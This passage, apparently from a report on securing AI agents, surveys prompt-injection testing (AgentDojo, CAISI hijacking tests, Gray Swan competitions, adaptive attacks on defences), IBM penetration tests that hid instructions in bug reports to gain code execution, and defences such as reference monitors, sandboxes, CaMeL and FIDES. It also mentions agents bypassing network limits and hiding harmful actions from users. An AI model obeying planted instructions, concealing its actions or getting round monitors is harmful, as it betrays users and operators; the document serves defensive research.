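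NIST also argues for monitoring and updating AI security continuously, rather than treating an assessment as finished. In June, it announced a mathematical proof in support of this, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Following this advice would mean redrawing a threat graph whenever someone adds a tool, a data source or a permission.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers what to do when an agent gets out of control during training or testing. Like the November draft, it uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier NIST documents used "AI". Its ten voluntary practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting, and notifying the government.

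The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit this definition, but a hijacking through prompt injection doesn't, because an attacker directs the agent. A SOC that finds its triage agent disconnecting servers may not know at first whether it has a control incident or a hijacking, so it needs a response plan that works for both.

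## Testing whole systems by attacking them

A threat graph shows which attacks might work on a system. Testers can confirm that an attack works only by carrying it out on the running system and checking what changed. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal, but that number depends heavily on what they count. For example, attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, have ranged from 0.5% to 63%.

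### How to build an attack test

Suppose a company wants to test the triage agent from the previous section, which reads tickets and can isolate machines. The company needs an environment where a successful attack does no harm, such as a copy of the network with its own SIEM, ticket queue and payment server. It also needs to give the agent a legitimate task, such as working through a morning's tickets, one of which contains the attacker's text.

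The testers then decide what the attacker can do and what counts as success. For example, the attacker might be able to type a username into the login page but not see the agent's replies, and the goal might be to get the payment server disconnected. The same agent could do much worse if the attacker can watch it and revise the username after each failure, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the testers also report what access the attacker had.

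To determine whether the attack succeeded, software checks whether the payment server is still connected. The agent's own report is less reliable, because a hijacked agent may omit the isolation from it. If the attacker instead wants a real intrusion dismissed, no machine changes state, so the testers have to compare each verdict with the correct answer, as Pandey and Bhujang did in their log experiment.

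A model's output varies from run to run, so the testers repeat each attack. They should also run the same tickets without the attacker's text to check whether the agent sometimes disconnects healthy servers anyway. The published account of Friendly Fire reports neither a number of attempts nor any control runs. The testers also need to count how many infected machines the agent still isolates, because an agent that never isolates anything would get a perfect security score.

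### AgentDojo and the government's hijacking tests

*AgentDojo* (2024) turned this kind of test into a shared benchmark, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. By 2026, the benchmark had more than 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel-booking service or Slack chat workspace. The attack text is placed where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. Fixed code, rather than a language model, then checks whether the agent took actions such as sending an email or moving money.

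AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary request from the user. Without this check, an agent that was unable to send a file would look secure against attacks that tell it to send one.

The benchmark's paper acknowledges that the attacks and defences are relatively simple. It also suggests limiting the length and format of the planted text, which would make the tests more realistic for something like a username field. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a 2026 successor, AgentDyn, which has longer and more open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of AgentDyn's outside data contains instructions that the agent should follow, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction it finds there.

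The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the benchmark's attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes how CAISI fixed bugs in the scenarios and added more serious goals for the attacker, including running a program from an untrusted address, sending out all of a user's cloud files, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

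The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some office tasks and measured them on others, so the attacks weren't simply fitted to the tasks used to test them. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't need to know much about the system around the model.

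CAISI warns against relying on average success rates, which can hide serious risks. Across five of the attacker's goals, the average success rate was 57%, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious script succeeded more often than average, and running one could enable many other attacks.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

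The jump from 11% to 81% came from tailoring the attack to the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time.

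Their automated attacks generate a text, test it on the system, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. In their online competition, more than 500 people tried to do the same by hand.

| Type of defence | Known attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request after the outside data | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model to resist injection (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
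| Separate filters (three products) | – | Above 90% |
| Separate filter (PIGuard) | – | 71% |
| Running the agent again without the user's request, to see whether it repeats an action (MELON) | – | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

These attackers had some advantages. Nasr and colleagues gave them large computing budgets to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When attacking the filters, the search program also had access to the filter's confidence scores, which outsiders usually don't have. The MELON result suggests that knowledge of the defence helps but isn't essential, since an attack designed without it still succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

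On a selected group of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time and the search program succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it is weak evidence of how a typical person would do. It does show that a defence can stop an automated attack and still fail against a determined group of people.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. They mainly criticise the evidence that defences work. Testers who only replay old attacks learn only whether a defence blocks those attacks, and the developer may have trained the defence on very similar ones.

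CAISI now tests models with both public attacks and attacks tailored to each model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, using a private benchmark with simulated emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, CAISI picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured it on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other downloadable models did, but not as long as the closed US models. This second test covered only one attacker goal and one entry point, with five runs, so the ranking is tentative. Still, the public attacks alone could have made GLM-5.2 seem immune.

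### Public competitions

Competitions pay many people to look for new attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, offering more than $170,000 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. Across 44 scenarios, they got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times, and eventually got every model to produce every behaviour they targeted. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those typed directly to the agent.

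Gray Swan then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour produced between 20% and 60% of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition that allowed only indirect attacks. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tools such as email or shopping, 15 programming, and 8 operating a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside data, could read the conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which action to aim for.

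In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user hid what had happened. Software checked the action, and a language model scored whether the reply hid it. Dziemian and colleagues consider their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see so much of the conversation.

The bound applies only to hidden attacks, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, almost twice its official success rate of 8.5%. When Opus 4.5 carried out a harmful action, its reply passed the concealment check less than a quarter of the time. A reply that discloses the action might help an email user undo the damage, but if a triage agent disconnects the payment server, customers can't pay even if the agent reports what it did.

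Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests its agent only with attacks developed on weak models could therefore overestimate the agent's security.

CAISI helped analyse the competition's data and argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions are most valuable for models that already resist known attacks. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan is also running a three-week contest that targets production agent software, which should come closer to testing whole products.

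### One model, six success rates

Participants in the later competition could try an attack in a chat, see how the agent responded, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of chats, or 12.8% of submissions. The 12.8% is probably too high because people tended to submit attacks that looked promising, and the 3.2% may be too low because it counts successful attacks that nobody submitted as failures.

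The earlier competition has a similar ambiguity. Its overall success rate was 12.7%, yet 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The difference is probably mostly because the official rate counts sessions with an agent rather than individual attempts, though averaging across categories could also contribute. The success rate for indirect attacks was 27.1% in that competition and 3.2% in the later one, but this doesn't show that agents became eight times safer, because the models, scenarios, definition of success and counting method all changed.

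Results for Opus 4.5 depend a lot on how the model was tested. Some come from the later competition, and others from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the testers counted | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| All chats with Opus 4.5 in the competition | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had beaten at least one model, tried on Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
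| One attempt with a strong attack (benchmark) | 4.7% |
| Ten attempts (benchmark) | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded (13 of 37) | 35.1% |
| 100 attempts (benchmark) | 63% |

The right figure depends on the attacker. Someone who has to trick a particular person into opening a document may get only one chance, while a stranger probing a web server can send hundreds of requests with little effort. The last row is therefore more relevant to a SOC, provided the attacker can tell which attempts worked or needs only one to work.

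The benchmark results also show that the attempts weren't independent. If each had a separate 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 38% of the time, and 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The actual figure for 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that attacks almost never worked in some scenarios and soon worked in others. CAISI found something similar when it repeated its five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have reached almost 100% if the attempts had been independent. Designers may find it more useful to know which scenarios attacks always succeed in than to know the average.

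Ratios leave out even more information. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions. Readers can't tell from the ratio alone how often the US models failed.

### What developers report about current models

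Recent results for leading models are hard to compare because each comes from a different kind of test.

| Model | Source and date | Test conditions | Result for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Gray Swan's external benchmark | Lowest score of any model up to then |
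| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Trajectory Labs for Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Code in auto mode, 720 attempts in 72 new scenarios | No successes |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Best of 31 public attacks | No successes |

OpenAI describes an improvement over its own earlier model, but customers can't tell from that comparison how often attacks still work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concluded that the earlier model, GPT-5.6, resisted direct injection better than before, but that its results on indirect injection left security dependent on the permissions and controls around the model.

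Anthropic describes Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as about as resistant as two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The record on Gray Swan's benchmark may therefore reflect a fairly small improvement. The Trajectory Labs test is the most relevant to users because it included the product's safeguards, but it covered only programming agents.

A customer would learn more from attack success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts, with the product's safeguards on and off. When VentureBeat compared three developers in early 2026, only Anthropic had published such figures, for up to 200 attempts. Even those figures wouldn't cover the customer's own tools, data and permissions.

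### Probes inside NVIDIA's research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues tried their method for assessing compositional risk, described in the previous section, on NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant. A user uploads documents and asks for a report. The assistant searches the documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches, and writes the final report.

If an outside tester plants a poisoned document and the report looks normal, the tester can't tell whether the search missed the document or the model read it and ignored the instruction. Ghosh and colleagues therefore placed probes inside the workflow. Some insert the attack directly into the search results or the user's request, and others measure its effect after each of three stages. They tested 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every combination five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. Measuring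 each run at all three stages gave 6,930 scores from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success).

The average score for attacks in outside data fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. Planted text seems to get lost as the assistant rewrites its work. The paper describes the two later stages as reducing the risk by 68% and 65%, but those reductions would leave a score of about 0.04. The published scores fit only if 68% and 65% are the shares of risk that remained after each stage.

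For attacks in the user's own request, the score rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. However, the direct and indirect scenarios also differed in content. In half of the eight direct scenarios, the user asked about making an illegal drug, while the 14 indirect ones included phishing links, false figures and biased advice. The rewriting may do little against a harmful request because the whole report is about that request.

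The falling score for indirect attacks is reassuring mainly because AI-Q's tools can only search. If an agent could isolate a machine during the first stage, it would do the damage before later stages could weaken the attack.

These scores also assume that the search found the poisoned document, because the attack is inserted after the search. To estimate the risk of the whole attack, a company would have to multiply the scores by the chance that the search finds the document, which can be zero, as the experiment with 100 logs showed. The probes are better for finding which component needs attention than for estimating that risk.

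For a few scenarios in which AI-Q often added irrelevant links or phrases, the researchers added an instruction to the last stage to leave out such material. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still fully succeeded in each scenario. They didn't check whether the instruction made ordinary reports worse.

A language model scored many of the runs. On a sample of 99 final reports, it matched the human score exactly 76.8% of the time and was within half a point 98% of the time. Its average score was slightly lower than the human average (0.27 compared with 0.30), so the published risks may be a little too low. The researchers released records of more than 10,000 runs, so others can check the scoring.

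### Two penetration tests of commercial agents

Most research on agent security uses open-source systems such as AI-Q because outsiders can inspect them. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two proprietary products that their team at IBM Research attacked in 2025 to find out whether stricter code reviews made such products safer.

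The first product helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, one group of agents looked for the cause and another could propose a change to the code. The testers had the source code and a separate copy of the system to attack. They considered one attacker who could only file a bug report and a second who could also change a project's code.

The weaker attacker could influence the fix the agents proposed, because the agents often relied on a bug report when it contradicted the code. The testers also hid instructions in the report that the agents read but that didn't appear on the formatted page a developer would see. The assistant gave detailed feedback after failed attacks, which would let an attacker practise on their own project before trying someone else's.

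The developers had limited the agents to a short list of commands, but some of these had little-known features that could start other programs. The testers used those features to gain remote code execution on the machine that hosted the assistant. From there, they could reach cloud storage holding copies of the other projects that used the service. The weakness in reading text threatened other customers because the command list, the container and the storage permissions also failed.

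The second product let users build their own chatbots, and the testers attacked it with an ordinary user's access. When they asked for code that would connect the host machine to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers didn't need the model for this, because a debugging feature directly ran any code a user supplied. The container that ran the code had no limits on outgoing connections and held security certificates and details of internal services. Some files also remained after a session ended, so one user might be able to read another's.

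A model that never obeyed planted instructions would have blocked the attacks that came through bug reports, but it would not have made the debugging feature any safer.

Eykholt and colleagues also asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The bug-fixing team treated a developer's tag as consent to anything the agents did, even though the developer couldn't see the hidden instructions. It also relied on the cloud platform's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the agents' actions came from a trusted internal service. Agentjacking gets past ordinary security software for a similar reason.

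The tests provide an account of complete attacks on real commercial systems, which benchmarks rarely offer. But they covered only two unnamed products, so they can't show how common these weaknesses are, and the researchers don't give success rates. The researchers also had the source code. They believe a determined attacker could have worked out the same things without it, but the tests don't establish how long that would take.

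The team also examined the February 2026 design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Its developers had added sandboxes and detailed lists of permitted users and tools, but the main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, usually with all the user's permissions. The rules had also become complicated enough that users could easily weaken them by mistake.

### Which parts researchers test

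Published research concentrates on the text that goes into the model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records in six databases. About 66% dealt mainly with the input layer, which includes prompt injection and attempts to bypass a model's refusals. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with the action layer, where tools run commands and code may escape from a sandbox. Papers on attacks outnumbered those on defences by almost four to one.

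The imbalance may be smaller than these figures suggest. Each paper was classified under one primary type of vulnerability, so a study that used planted text to make an agent run a harmful program could count as input research even if it also tested the action. The search may also have missed recent papers, work in other languages and papers that used unusual terms. One reviewer classified most of the papers, though a second reviewer agreed with 94% of the vulnerability labels in a sample of 15. Hossain and colleagues say the research doesn't match real-world risk, but a count of papers can't show how much risk each layer carries.

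In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 experimental studies and 11 benchmarks. They selected the 22 from a review of 66 studies, choosing those that had attacked an agent and released materials such as code, prompts or data. Most of the experiments involved a single agent, and most attacks went through its prompts, memory or tools. Attacks on complex teams of agents, on the relationship between people and agents, and over long periods received much less attention.

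Ten of the 11 benchmarks are associated with studies among the 22, so the benchmarks don't independently confirm the pattern. Requiring public materials also favours academic work on open systems. A company that tests its own product may never publish the attack, and the IBM tests would qualify only if the team had released its materials. Baek and colleagues say that their findings describe only the selected studies.

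## Designs that limit the damage when a part fails

Persistent attackers have eventually misled almost every model researchers have tested, so designers also need to limit what a successful attack can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. No current model can guarantee this, so ordinary software has to do it by checking the agent's actions, restricting the agent's access and tracking the sources of its information.

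### Checking every action outside the model

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs. Suppose the triage agent that can isolate machines wrongly concludes that an intruder controls the payment server and requests to isolate it. The monitor receives the names of the tool and the machine, looks the machine up in the company's inventory and finds that it is a server. Under the policy, only an analyst may isolate servers, so the monitor holds the request and records it. It would allow a request to isolate a laptop. The monitor never reads the model's reasons, so an attacker can't get the request approved by deceiving the model more convincingly.

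A monitor limits the damage only if no action can bypass it and no attacker can alter it. Several programs can share the monitoring, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy for network traffic, as long as together they cover every route an action could take. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping these programs small, because a misled agent may attack them too. A second language model makes a poor monitor because nobody can specify exactly which requests it will allow.

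### Sandboxes and credentials

If an agent can run code, that code may take actions that the monitor doesn't check, so it needs to run in a sandbox. For example, a code reviewer could test a suspicious library in a new container that holds a copy of the library and no passwords. The container's only network connection goes through a proxy that blocks all but a short list of destinations. Software deletes the container after the test. A hostile program like the one in Friendly Fire could still run there, but it would have little to steal and few places to send it.

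An agent may be able to get around its network restrictions through any service it is allowed to contact. In the OpenAI incident, the agents used the package service to make outside requests. The proxy should therefore restrict both which services the agent can contact and what requests it can send them.

When an agent needs access, short-lived credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage from misuse. For example, when the triage agent opens a ticket, a separate service could issue it a credential that expires after 15 minutes and only lets it read that ticket and isolate one laptop. A thief who found the credential the next day couldn't use it. The short life doesn't help much against prompt injection, because a misled agent can misuse the credential within seconds, but the narrow permissions limit the damage from both theft and prompt injection. Google advises developers to adapt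 an agent's permissions to the user's query and to trusted context, because an attacker could use untrusted text to influence which permissions the agent gets.

### Labels that follow the data

Access controls limit which files an agent can read, but not what it does with the contents. Information-flow control labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. The software that runs the tools enforces these restrictions, whereas prompt tags that mark a log field as untrusted work only if the model heeds them.

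When an output draws on several inputs, it carries the union of their labels:

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …

Suppose the triage agent reads an attacker's log entry and a confidential ticket about an employee. The company's policy forbids isolating a machine on the basis of untrusted data or sending confidential data to outside lookup services.

| Data | Labels | Can it justify isolating a machine? | Can it go to an outside service? |
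|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's log entry | Untrusted | No | Yes |
| Confidential ticket | Secret | Yes | No |
| Agent's summary of both | Untrusted, secret | No | No |

The summary carries both labels even if it mentions only the ticket, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's context influenced its output. If the agent saves the summary to memory and loads it with the next alert, everything it writes about that alert also carries both labels. Soon everything the agent handles carries the labels, and it can do almost nothing without breaking the policy.

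Labels that list permitted readers have the same problem, except that the lists shrink as data is combined. If analysts A, B and C may read one ticket and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. If the summary also covered a third ticket restricted to D and E, nobody would be allowed to read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent cut the share of AgentDojo's Slack tasks it completed from 93.3% to 20%, even without an attack. Researchers may find ways to drop unnecessary labels, for example by removing an input and checking whether the agent's choice changes. For now, the practical solution is to keep untrusted text out of the context where the model makes its plans.

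### How CaMeL works

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text, which the privileged model never sees. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this design by having the privileged model write its plan as a program.

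Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model can't see it.
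3. The quarantined model extracts an email address from the text.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the recipient's address. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, it can ask the user to approve it.

The last two steps fix a flaw in Willison's original design. There, an attacker who wrote the email couldn't add an action to the plan but could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, and the assistant would send the message to it.

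CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add branches to the plan, though the data can influence which existing branch the program takes. It also guarantees that data from a source the policy doesn't allow can't be used in a restricted action, because the interpreter checks the policy before each tool call. It doesn't guarantee that the data is true.

The second part holds only if the interpreter tracks labels correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a secret determines whether a program changes a value, CaMeL labels the value as secret only if it changes, although an unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. CaMeL also reruns failed programs from a loop that doesn't track labels. Each attempt can reveal whether the policy blocked it, and repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

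### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers originally reported that it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, a figure cited in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). Some later tests by other researchers produced much lower figures. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

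Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on. A second model's successes fell from 34 to 18. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are about 20 to 27 percentage points, but the drop was similar for both models. The checks probably caused most of the drop, because they forbid some of the tasks. For example, an agent can't pay a bill described in an untrusted file if the policy forbids payments determined by untrusted data.

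CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence.

### Later versions of CaMeL

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that runs inside an interpreter whose security properties they proved with a proof checker. Randori first practises in an artificial environment, so it can correct its program without reading untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs while enforcing its policies. Across three models, attackers succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

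Part of this improvement comes from accepting more risk. Randori's plan can include an endorsement, which makes the interpreter treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. Removing this option reduced successes from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Both successful attacks relied on an endorsement.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's plan before any of it runs. In one example, a SOC requires the incident-response team to approve isolating any machine. CaMeL might spend a long time analysing an alert and find only at the last step that it has no approval. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every order in which its steps could happen, then searches for a path that isolates a machine without approval. If it finds one, it sends the planning model a description of the path, and the model can add the missing step. The map simplifies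 loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

Planning in advance is harder when an agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Alert triage may fall between AgentDojo tasks and computer use, since analysts often follow written procedures but one lookup can unexpectedly lead to another.

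### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model examine it. It can also open the variable, but the planner's context then takes on the data's labels, which restricts its later actions. This restriction resembles Meta's Rule of Two, except that software applies it as soon as the agent reads the data.

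FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information through. Suppose a user asks the agent to check whether an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no. An attacker may be able to change the answer but can't fit a new instruction into it, so the policy can let the planner act on the answer without receiving the email's text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. In the absence of attacks, the agents completed these shares of AgentDojo's tasks:

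| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost ability in three of the four settings. It made the agent worse at travel tasks, where the policy already allowed most actions and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel result to 68%.

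The researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the unprotected agent, 21 on FIDES without policy checks and none on FIDES with them. Two of their choices made the zero easier to reach. First, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels fitted the attacks in advance. A company using FIDES would have to guess which fields an attacker might use. Second, they excluded a few attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful, including some that changed a message's text without affecting the agent's actions. The owner of a triage agent might care about such changes, because the agent's main output is text.

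FIDES's formal guarantee is narrower than noninterference. It prevents forbidden data from flowing directly into an action, but an observer might still learn something about that data by seeing which actions the agent takes.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL follows one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Each pattern gives up some flexibility to limit what untrusted text can do.

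| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to results | Mislead it through the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Changing the plan | Alter what goes into a call, such as an email's text |
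| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Comparing documents while reading them | Get their own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads outside text | Planning around what the text says | Change the values the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Tasks that nobody can program in advance | Change the data the program handles |
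| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Details from the conversation | Mislead the model through any text that remains |

A SOC could process a batch of alerts with map-reduce, in which a separate model reads each alert and returns a severity from one to five, and ordinary code sorts the queue. An attacker's log entry could then distort only the score of the alert that contains it, whereas it could affect the description of the whole batch if one model summarized all the alerts together. The separate models would miss attacks that are visible only across several alerts, so the SOC would need another way to find those.

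### Turning a request into a policy

All these designs enforce whatever policy people give them, even if it is wrong. A user might tell an agent not to share sensitive data with outsiders, but not say which data is sensitive or who counts as an outsider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a correct translation of an instruction into a policy should allow and forbid the same actions as the instruction in every situation the system can reach, which no software can check with certainty.

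In CaMeLoT, a language model proposes rules based on the user's request, and ordinary code rejects any that refer to tools that don't exist. A rule can pass this check and still be wrong. For example, one policy in the paper requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing, but an agent could satisfy it by dismissing every alert as harmless.

A company can reduce the risk by having its security team set a fixed upper limit on what the agent may do, then letting a model tighten that limit for each task. If the model makes a mistake, it may block useful work or leave in place a permission the task doesn't need, but it can't grant anything the security team has forbidden.

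### Covering every route to an action

A monitor has to determine what a request would do. This is fairly easy when the request names a tool that isolates machines, but much harder when an agent clicks a point on the screen, since the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious website. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system for browser agents that checks the resulting web requests instead of the clicks. Other desktop programs often have no equivalent place to put a check.

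Attacks can also spread through messages between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL without extra policies on tool arguments. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. An attacker's instruction in the database stayed hidden from the first two agents' planners. But the coordinator included the database text in its request to the third agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The third agent's planner therefore read the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. CaMeL's guarantee held for each agent but not for the three together, as with the secure machines that leaked when McCullough connected them.

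Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new design. The drop from 0.2% to zero is too small to show much by itself, and the database attack is better evidence that the separate channels matter. The new design completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

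### When the data is false

Foerster and colleagues showed how false data can defeat a fixed plan. Their agent's plan included closing any cookie notice that appeared on a web page. When they put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site, even though the attacker hadn't added a step to the plan. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, can catch some of these tricks, but the researchers designed attacks against both checks.

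Both times Randori failed, the user had asked it to read a file and pay the bill described there, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of information-flow control. Labels can show that a stranger could have written the bill, but not whether the user owes the money.

This limit matters more in security analysis than in most other work, because analysts judge text that an attacker may have written. Suppose a SOC forbids its triage agent from closing an alert on the basis of untrusted data. Nearly every alert contains such data, so the agent could close almost none of them. If the SOC instead marks the log fields as trusted, an attacker can plant a cover story in them and get a real intrusion dismissed.

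A better policy might let untrusted text raise an alert's priority but not lower it. To close an alert, the agent would need evidence that the attacker couldn't have written, such as an approved maintenance record for the right machine and time. An information-flow system could enforce this because it tracks where each piece of evidence came from. Attackers could still flood the analysts with false alarms, and harmless alerts without independent evidence would stay in the queue, so the SOC would save less time.

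### How much human approval helps

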